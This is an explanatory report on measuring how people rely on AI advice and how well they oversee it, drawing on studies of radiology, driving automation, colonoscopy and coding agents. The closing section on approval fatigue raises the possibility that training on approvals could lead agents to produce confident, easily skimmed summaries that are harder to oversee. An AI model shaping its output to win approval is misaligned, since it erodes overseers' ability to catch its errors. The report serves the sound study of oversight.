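If *c* and *w* stay the same, the team's accuracy falls by *c* + *w* − 1 percentage points for each point of accuracy the AI loses. That is 0.25 points for team A and 0.75 for team B, so a 10-point fall in the AI's accuracy lowers team A's accuracy by 2.5 points and team B's by 7.5.

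If the AI's accuracy rose to 95%, Team B would do better than Team A, scoring 96.25% against 93.75%, because A would still reject some good advice. B is the better team if the AI is sure to stay very accurate, but a hospital can seldom be sure of that. In practice, people may also change how they respond when the AI starts making more mistakes.

The slope can also mislead if the hospital reports it alone. A team that accepted 70% of correct advice and 5% of wrong advice would also have a slope of 0.65, but with the original AI it would be right only 72.5% of the time. The hospital needs both acceptance rates as well as the difference between them.

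### What ordinary records leave out

The two-team example assumes that someone knows which 100 pieces of advice were wrong, but many patients go home and never have the follow-up scan that would show whether the advice was right. In hiring, recruiters may never learn this, because they don't find out how a rejected candidate would have done in the job.

The radiologist's first judgement is usually missing as well. If the AI's flag is on the screen when she opens the scan, she never forms a judgement without it. This makes even accept-on-wrong hard to interpret, because her answer can match the AI's wrong advice without her relying on it. Suppose a radiologist ignores the AI and gets 95% of scans right when the AI is right and 70% when it is wrong. Her final answers will match 95% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice, the same as team A's.

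Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that avoid this problem, and Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe them in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Both measures use only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed and one of them was right.

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and the AI was right.
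- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which she keeps her right answer, out of those where she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

The radiologist who ignores the AI would score 0% on relative AI reliance and 100% on relative self-reliance, so the two scores together distinguish her from a careful user of AI advice.

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recorded a judgement before participants saw the AI's advice, so laboratories can calculate measures that most hospitals can't. Twenty of the 22 also used novices, mainly members of the public or online crowd workers, so their results don't give a hospital a reliable benchmark for its own staff.

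Chatbots widen the gap in the records. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that conversation logs record what users type next but mostly not what they believe or later decide. A doctor may argue with a chatbot for ten minutes and then follow its first suggestion, or thank it and then disregard its advice.

Hospitals often have the override rate, the share of AI outputs that people reject, but it doesn't show whether people reject the right ones. A high rate is therefore not enough to show that people are vigilant or that the tool is bad. Team A overrides 115 of its 1,000 pieces of advice, or 11.5%. A hypothetical team C that overrides the same share at random would accept 88.5% of both correct and wrong advice. It would be right in about 808 cases, which is worse than the AI alone.

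A high override rate may also be a response to poor alerts. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes medication warnings that appear so often, and with so little relevance, that clinicians override many of them. Some overrides are sensible, but others let prescribing errors through. A combined count does not show whether the clinicians or the warnings need attention.

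### Ways of finding out who was right

When correct answers arrive late or are expensive to get, Lee suggests that organisations check a sample of cases or use proxy signals, such as disagreements between people and the AI. Disagreements are easy to find, but an audit limited to them can give the wrong result. All 25 of team B's overrides were justified, compared with 70 of team A's 115 (61%). An auditor who examined only overrides would rank B first and miss the 75 wrong outputs that B accepted.

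**Seeded cases**, such as old scans with bleeds that the AI missed, directly test whether radiologists accept the AI's errors. The system has to intercept the radiologist's report before it reaches a patient's record, and it can then notify her that the scan was a test. Because the hospital already knows the answers, it can immediately calculate how often radiologists accept the AI's errors (accept-on-wrong). It also needs to include some cases that the AI got right, or radiologists will learn to expect a bleed in every odd-looking scan.

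How many seeded cases a hospital needs depends on the size of the change it wants to detect. About 20 per team would usually be enough to tell team A from team B, because 30% and 75% are far apart. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would take about 350 cases before the change and 350 after, using the conventional 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If 1 scan in 100 is seeded, each set of 350 takes 35,000 scans to collect, so a single department will detect a large drop in vigilance long before it can measure a gradual decline.

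Seeding more test scans gives faster answers but makes errors more common than in ordinary work, a weakness it shares with pre-launch tests. It also takes time away from real patients. Radiologists may recognise a test from the scanner's image style or the lack of a matching patient in the emergency department. Suitable scans also run out. After an update, the AI may correctly flag a bleed it used to miss, so the hospital has to run the old scans through the new version before reusing them.

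**A blind second reading** uses real cases instead. The hospital draws a random sample of signed reports and gives the scans to another radiologist, who sees neither the AI's output nor the first report. A third radiologist can settle disagreements. The sample should include many cases in which the first radiologist accepted the AI's advice, because those cases contain the hidden errors.

Team B accepted 975 pieces of advice, of which 75 were wrong. A random sample of 200 accepted cases would contain about 15 errors, or 7.7%, which gives an estimate of 75 errors across all 975. Checking the overrides would add the 25 errors that B caught, giving an accept-on-wrong rate of 75 out of 100. A sample of the same size from team A would contain only about 7 errors, so chance would affect the estimate more.

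This method depends on the second reader being right. If she tends to miss the same faint bleeds as the AI and the first radiologist, all three agree and the hospital counts an error as a success. Suppose she finds only 50 of team B's 75 accepted errors. B's accept-on-wrong rate then appears to be 50 out of 75, or 67%. The method also takes a second skilled person's time for every case. Unlike seeding, though, a prompt second reading may find a real missed bleed while doctors can still treat it.

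**Recording a judgement before showing the AI's output** supplies the missing *h*₀. The radiologist looks at the scan and enters "bleed" or "no bleed", then sees the software's answer and can revise her own. Once the correct answers are known from another source, the hospital can calculate changed-to-wrong, regret and both of Schemmer's measures.

Asking radiologists to answer before they see the AI's advice changes the work being measured. A radiologist who has already given an answer may read the scan more carefully, or defend her first view against good advice. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* used this two-step procedure and did not find the change in trust ratings seen in an earlier experiment. The paper suggests that answering first may have altered how participants saw the advice relative to their own performance. If the hospital uses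 the extra step in only a sample of cases, reliance may look better in that sample than in the rest.

In practice, a busy radiologist can click "no bleed" on every scan and do her thinking after the AI's answer appears, which would make the AI seem to catch many bleeds she had missed. She also has a good idea of the AI's answer before she opens the scan, unless the hospital hides the tool's ranking of the worklist.

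**Delayed outcomes**, such as a repeat scan, the findings at surgery or a return to the emergency department, create no extra work for the radiologist. Hospital staff can link them to the original decision months later. They come from real patients under real working conditions, and they can expose errors that the AI and everyone who read the scan missed.

However, outcome data cover a selected group of patients. Doctors order more scans when the first report mentions a possible bleed, so they are more likely to discover false alarms than missed bleeds. A small bleed that heals by itself may never appear in the data. Treatment can also make it hard to tell whether a flag was correct, because a patient who recovers after the team acts on it might have recovered anyway. And if outcomes take six months to arrive, they reflect how the team worked six months ago, possibly with an earlier version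 of the software.

These methods are more useful together. A hospital could use seeded cases to quickly estimate how often radiologists accept an AI reading that misses a bleed, and compare that with estimates from second readings and outcomes. If radiologists catch 90% of the seeded errors but second readers keep finding bleeds the radiologists missed, the seeded cases are probably too easy or too recognisable.

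### When software combines or assigns decisions

With the head CT tool, the radiologist sees the AI's output and makes the decision. In other systems, software combines the person's answer with the AI's or assigns each case to one of them. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves results about both of these arrangements. The paper uses "calibration" in its statistical sense, which applies to predictions rather than trust. A predictor is calibrated for a group of cases if its stated probability matches how often the event happens in that group. If it gives a set of scans a 60% chance of showing a bleed, 60% of them should show one.

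Calibration depends on how finely one divides the cases. Suppose the AI gives each of 200 scans a 60% chance of containing a bleed, and 120 of them do. A radiologist can tell apart two kinds of scan, 100 of each, with bleeds in 80% of the first kind and 40% of the second. As in the mathematical model, she answers at random within each kind, with an 80% chance of saying "bleed" for the first and a 40% chance for the second.

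She therefore says "bleed" for 80 scans of the first kind, 64 of which contain one, and for 40 of the second kind, 16 of which do. Software that receives only her answer and the AI's 60% can at best give all 120 scans a probability of 80/120, or 67%. That is too low for the first kind (80%) and too high for the second (40%). She knew the difference, but the system reduced her judgement to a single word.

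Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the best possible combination of an AI's probabilities and a person's answer stays calibrated for the groups the AI distinguishes. It is miscalibrated for the groups the person distinguishes if her answers are not fully predictable, the AI gives the same output to two of her groups, and the event occurs more often in one of those groups than in the other. The theorem also requires the combined prediction to preserve the AI's distinctions. In a simulation, the average gap between stated and actual probability was zero across the AI's groups. Across the person's groups, it was 9 percentage points when the person and the AI used overlapping information and 14 when they used separate information.

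The paper then examines a method from Kerrigan and colleagues, which adjusts the AI's probabilities using a table of how often the person gives each answer when each answer is true. The method assumes that, for any given true answer, the person's answers are unrelated to the AI's. This is doubtful when both use the same image, because the method may count the same evidence twice. The paper proves that even perfect AI probabilities can become miscalibrated when the method combines them with an informative answer from a person.

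A test using 28,997 classifications of everyday images by 145 people supported this, as the best-calibrated version of the AI never gave the best combined predictions. In another test, on images of skin lesions, a simulated human saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. There the best-calibrated AI did give the best combined predictions, as the theory predicts when the human and the AI have separate information. So it isn't enough for a hospital to check the AI's probabilities and the radiologist's accuracy separately. It also has to test the merged output, including on the kinds of scan that radiologists tell apart.

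Assigning each case to either the person or the AI avoids the merging problem, because the final prediction comes from one of them unchanged. The difficulty is then in choosing between them, which is done by software called a rejector. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the rejector makes the best choices only if it can distinguish cases finely enough to identify those where the person is more likely to be right than the AI. These distinctions may have to be finer when the person is more expert.

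When the person has information that the system lacks, even the best rejector will usually fall short of the ideal. For example, a radiologist may have heard from the emergency doctor that a patient fell down the stairs. This shortfall disappears only if such information never changes whether the person or the AI is the better judge. The hospital can't measure the shortfall from routine records, because they cover the performance of only one of the two on each case. It would have to send a random sample of cases to both the radiologist and the AI, then establish the right answers.

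## How do reliance and skill change over months of use?

Even a careful measurement of reliance describes only the weeks in which the hospital made it. People may check less as they get used to an AI, or they may learn when it fails and check more selectively. Few researchers have followed users long enough to see which happens. The most informative studies are of driving, colonoscopy and software development, and none followed people for more than about six months.

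### Drivers in their first month

A car with partial automation steers, keeps its speed and holds its distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab lent volunteers such cars for four weeks each and recorded how the volunteers behaved.

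In the first trial, ten people drove a Volvo S90 with adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed and distance, and Pilot Assist, which also keeps the car in the centre of its lane. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) counted drivers as disengaged when they were handling electronics or had both hands off the wheel. The longer people used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to disengage. After a month, they were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). IIHS issued these figures as a correction after finding errors in its original coding of the Volvo videos.

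Behaviour that becomes 17 times as likely can still be rare. If drivers began with both hands off the wheel 0.1% of the time, they would have ended at 1.7%. The sample was also small, and volunteers who know that a camera is running may behave well at first and then forget about it. But forgetting the camera should affect manual driving too, and disengagement with Pilot Assist rose relative to manual driving.

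Cruise control alone did not have this effect. Reagan and colleagues found that as the month went on, drivers using it were disengaged about as often as in manual driving, or less. A driver using cruise control still has to steer, which may keep her attention on the road. But the evidence is thin, since IIHS reported that only four of the ten drivers used cruise control by itself once they knew both systems. The finding also conflicts with *Behavior Change over Time When Driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2022), which analyzed ten drivers and found that their odds of disengagement rose more from the first two weeks to the next two with cruise control than without it.

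*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) later covered 29 Volvo drivers in three groups. The first two groups were more likely to be distracted or to drive hands-free with Pilot Assist in weeks three and four than in weeks one and two. The third group behaved about the same in both halves of the month, but only because these drivers were inattentive from the start. They were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used Pilot Assist, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

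This third group had the newest software, including revised attention reminders. The researchers had also started recruiting only people who drove a lot on highways, so they could not tell whether the software or the drivers caused the difference. They suspect that long hours on the roads where the system works best led people to relax sooner. If so, a hospital that first measures its heaviest users after two weeks could find a steady level of reliance and miss the earlier change.

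The same organisations also studied 14 people who had never used partial automation before and who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) examined how these drivers adapted to the car's attention reminders. If a sensor detected no turning force on the steering wheel for a short time, the display prompted the driver to apply some. If the driver did not respond, the warnings escalated until the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

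IIHS reports that the drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with the automation on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalated warnings fell by 64%. Around the reminders, the drivers looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before they had to nudge the wheel, so an analyst who tracked only the escalated warnings would have wrongly concluded that they had become more attentive.

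Drivers responded to the reminders within about three seconds on average. About half of the reminders came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, so the rise in their number partly reflects a crude sensor. According to the car news site Teslarati, the study concluded that safeguards can "beneficially shape behavior both immediately and in the longer term", but also warned of unintended consequences. Drivers differed a great deal, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Trials this small cannot show whether these changes in behaviour would lead to more crashes.

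### Finding polyps without the AI

Separately from any lapse in attention, regular use of AI may weaken people's own ability to do the work, leaving them worse off whenever the AI is absent or wrong. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. It draws on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in.

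The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors are judged partly on their adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which they find at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspected polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. The software was on or off depending on the date of the examination, so doctors who used AI regularly also worked without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived,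 to give doctors time to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations done without it (22.4%). The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower than before.

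Something other than AI may have caused the fall, because the study had no comparison centres that continued without AI. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those that used AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients in the main comparison. Doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

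Part of the pattern could be chance. Detection rates fell by 8.4 and 12.1 points at the two centres that started highest, at 29.4% and 39.7%. At the other two, which started at 21.7% and 22.9%, the published counts imply falls of only about 1 and 4 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean could have contributed, because unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. That would help explain why rates fell further at some centres than at others, but it should also have raised the rates at the weaker centres, and those fell too. Chance can explain the overall fall only if the four centres' combined detection rate was unusually high that autumn.

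Doctors also varied widely around the average. Detection by the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while detection by the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Nobody has a good explanation for this difference, and with so few doctors, it may reflect a few individuals more than their sex.

The doctors found 0.063 advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) per examination, about the same as the 0.062 they found before. This is only mildly reassuring because the confidence interval extends about 0.03 in each direction, so the data are compatible with a fall of nearly half.

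van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) object to calling the result a loss of skill. In a letter published under the same title as the study, they describe "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less once a tool does it reliably and turn their attention to other tasks. An endoscopist whose software points out polyps might concentrate on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need if the AI is missing or misleading.

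If doctors had reallocated their effort successfully, we would expect them to do better with the AI than before it arrived. They found adenomas in 25.3% of AI-assisted examinations (186 of 734), slightly below the original 28.4%. The difference could be chance, and a change in patients or pace could have lowered both rates. Still, these figures show no sign that the AI made up for what the doctors had stopped doing.

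Even if AI caused the fall in detection, the doctors may have kept their skill and simply searched less hard. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. They also argue that the passage of time is an unlikely explanation, because the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change in a few months. The same argument makes a true loss of skill less likely. A hospital could test this by asking the doctors to take special care on days without AI. Detection would recover at once if they had only lost attention, but would take practice to recover if they had lost skill.

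In a reply printed with the letters, the investigators say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, and they call for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real. The study is therefore a good reason for a hospital to check its radiologists' unaided performance, but it is not enough evidence to predict that they will lose a fifth of their detection rate.

### Approving more and interrupting more

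The data on coding agents are more encouraging, though harder to interpret. Claude Code is an AI agent from Anthropic that edits files and runs commands to complete programming tasks. By default, users must approve each action, but they can turn on automatic approval. They can also interrupt the agent at any time.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

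These trends fit together if experienced users have changed how they oversee the agent. A new user who approves every action can stop a mistake by refusing permission, so she seldom needs to interrupt. Someone who has turned on automatic approval has to watch the work and interrupt when something goes wrong. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring and argues that effective oversight doesn't require approving every action.

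By contrast, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article on the news site The Decoder, comments that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, because a rise from 5% to 9% is an 80% increase but means only 4 more interrupted turns out of 100.

Neither reading includes a count of the agent's mistakes. Like a hospital's override rate, the interruption rate does not show whether people step in at the right moments, and some interruptions have causes other than mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other interruptions came from users who had enough help to continue alone or wanted to do the next step themselves. It is still unknown how often experienced users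 accept the agent's wrong output.

The comparison also involves some selection. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent, or had bad experiences with it, probably stopped using it long before reaching 750. Experienced users may also take on harder work that needs more human input. And because new users start with manual approval, some of the shift may come from people finding a setting they would have preferred from the first day.

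Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is limited evidence, because the AI classified which tasks had succeeded, the software was improving over the same period, and the company sells the product. The staff may have learned to rely on the agent appropriately, or they may have changed little while the agent got better.

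Mitchell and colleagues cite work by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These assumptions save time and are often right, but users who rely on them can miss errors that a plan or test does not reveal. A developer who makes these assumptions may still regularly interrupt the agent for other reasons.

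### How people revise their trust

Several models describe how experience changes trust. Wong and colleagues credit Muir, who proposed a dynamic model of trust in 1987, with the first study devoted to trust in automation. In models of this kind, a person relies on the machine, sees the result, adjusts her trust and starts the next case with that new level of trust.

*Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to teams. Its framework adds the team's processes and the phases of its work to the usual influences on trust, which are the person, the technology and the environment. It is meant to let organisations manage trust as it develops. The paper reviews an earlier model by Hoff and Bashir, which separates three influences on trust: a person's general tendency to trust automation, her current situation, and what she learns by using a particular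 system. A new user has hardly any learned trust, so a test at launch mostly measures the other two.

*MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) proposes that in medicine, an AI's design affects how clinicians interact with it and respond, which in turn affects the quality of their decisions and patient safety. Three feedback loops, working over different periods, carry the effects of experience back into this chain. The framework is based on a review of 52 publications, with no new measurements, so it can help a hospital decide what to track but can't predict how fast its doctors will change.

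These models leave open whether experience makes trust more accurate. That depends on what people find out. Let *e* be the AI's error rate and *d* the share of its errors that the radiologist discovers. If she assumes that every other case went well, then

apparent reliability = 1 − *e* × *d*

Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and she discovers half of its errors, so it seems to her to be right 95% of the time. She then checks less and discovers only a fifth of the errors, so it seems to be right 98% of the time. Her trust has risen although the AI has not improved, and the apparent improvement gives her a reason to check even less. If she learned the right answer in every case, *d* would be 1 and her estimate would settle at the true figure of 90%.

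This could help explain why experience seems to have different effects in different jobs. Most glances away from the road end harmlessly, so a driver gets little warning that she is relying too much on the car. An endoscopist seldom learns the same day that she missed a polyp. Programmers can run the code and often see it fail within minutes. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test, and that the shift from approving to monitoring may be slower, or look different, where checking an output takes as much expertise as producing it. The explanation also fits the experiments that Berger and colleagues reviewed, in which teams tended to do better with feedback. But nobody has tested it directly by giving some users feedback for several months and withholding it from others.

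Feedback is especially poor when the AI flags nothing. Karraz and Shahin use the term "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of an alert as evidence that a patient is fine, without considering how often the AI misses things. They expect it to grow as clinicians come to trust a system. If a doctor then misses a diagnosis, the incident report may record only a human error, because there was no AI alert to blame.

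Karraz and Shahin argue that asking doctors to commit to a view before they see the AI's answer does not prevent this, because there is no recommendation to trigger the request. That is true of a system that asks only about flagged scans. But a radiologist has to report every scan, so the hospital could ask for her view first on a sample of all scans, flagged or not. The harder problem is the extra time this would take.

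### When an update changes the AI's mistakes

A user's accurate picture of an AI can also go out of date overnight. A radiologist may have learned over several months that the detector is less reliable on scans blurred by movement, so she reads those more carefully and goes faster through the rest. Her reliance is well calibrated, but only as long as the detector keeps failing on the same kinds of scans.

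*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) showed that updating an AI to be more accurate can make the team perform worse, because the new version behaves in ways that conflict with what users have learned.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds the AI finds | 90 | 94 |
| Bleeds the AI misses | 10, all in blurred scans | 6, all in scans taken after surgery |
| Missed bleeds that the radiologist finds | 8 | 2 |
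| Bleeds the team finds | 98 | 96 |

The update corrected all ten of the old errors but introduced six new ones, in scans that the radiologist had learned to check less carefully. As a result, the team detected two fewer bleeds than before, even though the AI alone detected four more.

Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring how compatible an update is with users' experience:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

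Here the old version found 90 bleeds and the new version finds 84 of them, so compatibility is 84/90, or 93%. A score of 100% would mean the new version makes no errors where people had learned to rely on the old one. Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary training methods do not produce compatible updates, and suggested adding a penalty for new errors during training. Developers then have to decide how much accuracy to give up for compatibility.

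The radiologist could learn the new pattern, but this may take a long time. If the department sees 50 bleeds a month, the new version will miss about 3 and she will notice 1 of those. After a few months she may have seen enough misses to suspect that the software is less reliable on scans taken after surgery, but by then the provider may have updated it again.

Field evidence on updates is much weaker. The Volvo drivers' cars received two software updates during the three years of data collection, but the researchers could not attribute the differences between groups to them. Anthropic found that between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work by its coding agent (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, while a typical turn lasted about 45 seconds. Growth was smooth across model releases, without the sharp jumps expected if the software's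 capability were the only cause. This suggests that users didn't reset their habits with each release. The data do not show where each new model introduced errors that the old one had avoided, so it is unclear whether they should have.

### What a test before launch could have predicted

Some of these changes would have been easy to find in advance. Testers told to look at a phone without triggering the Tesla's reminders would probably have worked out the timing of the reminders within a few drives. They would also have noticed the warnings that appeared when they were already holding the wheel. But they could not have learned how many ordinary owners would behave this way, or how soon.

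The length of a trial also affects what it finds. Two weeks with frequent highway drivers would have revealed the heavy distraction in the third Volvo group, but two weeks with the other two groups would have understated it. A single session could even have suggested that partial automation makes drivers more attentive. *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior* reports that people new to partial automation paid more attention to their surroundings in their first session with it than when driving manually.

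An update is the most predictable change, at least in its effect on the software. Before installing a new version, a hospital can run it and the old one on the same archived scans, list the bleeds that only the new version misses, and show them to its radiologists. The hospital still needs to check whether the radiologists change how they read scans.

A short test could not have shown how Polish doctors would perform after three months of regular AI use. But the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy had advised caution about loss of skill in its 2019 guidelines, two years before the doctors' centres introduced the software. An assessor could have used that warning to plan a later check and to record how well the doctors worked without AI before launch.

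Someone with data only from after the launch would have seen doctors at these centres find adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it, and might have credited the software with a gain of almost 3 percentage points. But the rate before the launch was 28.4%, so detection had fallen in both groups. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have overstated the benefit of AI in this way, because the doctors in their comparison groups had already been using it.

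## How does workload affect the people who oversee?

The Polish endoscopists may have found fewer adenomas because they were hurrying, but the study could not check this. An overseer with too much to review may approve outputs she has barely read, and one with too little to do may stop paying attention, so a hospital needs to measure its overseers' workload as well as their accuracy.

### Measuring workload

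The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, a person rates its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, how badly she thinks she performed, her effort and her frustration, each from 0 to 100. She then goes through the 15 possible pairs of these six factors and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to her workload. The overall score weights each rating by how often she picked that factor:

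workload = sum of (rating × times picked) ÷ 15

Suppose that after a night shift a radiologist rates time pressure 90, mental demand 80, effort 70, performance 40, frustration 50 and physical demand 10. When she compares them in pairs and picks the one that contributed more to her workload, she picks them 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 times. Weighting each rating by its number of picks gives a score of 1,110 ÷ 15, or 74. Researchers often skip the comparisons and take a plain average, which here gives 57, mainly because the low rating for physical demand now counts as much as the others. A hospital that compares scores over time therefore has to use the same version throughout.

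| Measure | What it records | Use during normal work |
|---|---|---|
| NASA Task Load Index | How demanding the work felt | At the end of a shift, but too slow after every scan |
| Secondary task, such as pressing a button at each tone | Spare attention, since slower responses suggest that the main task is using more of it | Mostly in simulators, because it distracts people from patients |
| Time per case | How long each decision took | Continuously, from software logs |
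| Physiological signals, such as heart rate or pupil size | Bodily signs of effort or stress | Possible with wearable sensors or cameras, but intrusive and easily confused by coffee, stairs or a change in lighting |

Time per case is the easiest of these to collect, but it can stay the same while the work changes. In one comparison cited in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, average reading times for mammograms with and without AI differed by three seconds (146 and 149 seconds). The radiologists might have done the same work each time, or they might have spent less time searching and more time considering the AI's marks when they had its help.

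Trends in the logs are more informative. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, and for review times that don't rise when the AI's work gets more complex. Either could mean that an overseer is paying less attention. Review times could also fall because she has gained experience, so a hospital would need seeded cases to find out whether she still catches errors.

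### Too much work and too little

In an opinion piece in Business Today, a partner at the consultancy KPMG in India describes a tenfold increase in the AI outputs to be reviewed and warns that at such volumes "review can quietly become approval". He gives no data, but a reviewer couldn't keep working in the same way after such an increase. Someone who reviews for six hours a day has 7.2 minutes for each output if there are 50, and 43 seconds if there are 500.

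Pressure also makes people favour the answer that takes less work. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she overrides the tool, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. A doctor with a full waiting room has a reason to go along with the flag, even if that leads to a needless procedure. In head CT, the easier answer may instead be to accept that an unflagged scan is clear, which saves a careful search.

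Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), explain such lapses through attention. People with several tasks shift their attention from a machine that seems reliable to tasks that need it more. In experiments they review, participants who monitored an automated system while doing other tasks by hand missed more of its failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. This difference disappeared when monitoring was their only task, so testing radiologists in a quiet room, away from their other work, could hide the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice does not reliably overcome it.

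Overseers who have nothing else to do face a different problem. Lisanne Bainbridge, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), drew on earlier vigilance research to argue that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She also noted that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. If the machine decides faster than the operator can follow, the operator can't check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

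Improving the AI makes the overseer's job duller. The table shows what happens if the AI's error rate falls from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100.

| | 50 outputs a day | 500 outputs a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each output | 7.2 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Errors a day at 1 in 20 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Errors a day at 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Average review time per error at 1 in 20 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 14 minutes |
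| Average review time per error at 1 in 100 | 12 hours | 72 minutes |

If the overseer checked 50 outputs a day and 1 in 20 were wrong, only about 8% of her days would have no wrong outputs (0.95^50). If 1 in 100 were wrong, 61% of her days would have none (0.99^50). She would then spend most days confirming correct answers, which would give her little practice in spotting wrong ones and good reason to expect the next output to be right.

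The better AI is not necessarily more dangerous. Suppose she used to catch 80% of the errors, so that 0.5 a day got past her. The improved AI makes only 0.5 errors a day, so even if she stopped checking altogether, no more errors would get through than before. But if the organisation also raises the volume to 500 outputs a day, the AI makes 5 errors a day, and she has to catch 90% of them, in a tenth of the time per output, to keep the number that get through at 0.5. The remaining errors may also be the hardest for people to see, or the most harmful, and no one could tell that from the error rate or the volume.

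### Approval fatigue

AI agents that ask permission for each step can leave their users with many small decisions. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for when users approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them. For each request, users are supposed to remember the agent's plan, what it has already done and what could go wrong, while also trying to get their own work done. The records they have to use are long, technical and produced faster than they can read them.

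Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat user approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may use it in further training. If tired users approve whatever reads fluently, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next version harder to oversee. To test this hypothesis, developers would need to compare approvals with an independent check of the agent's work.

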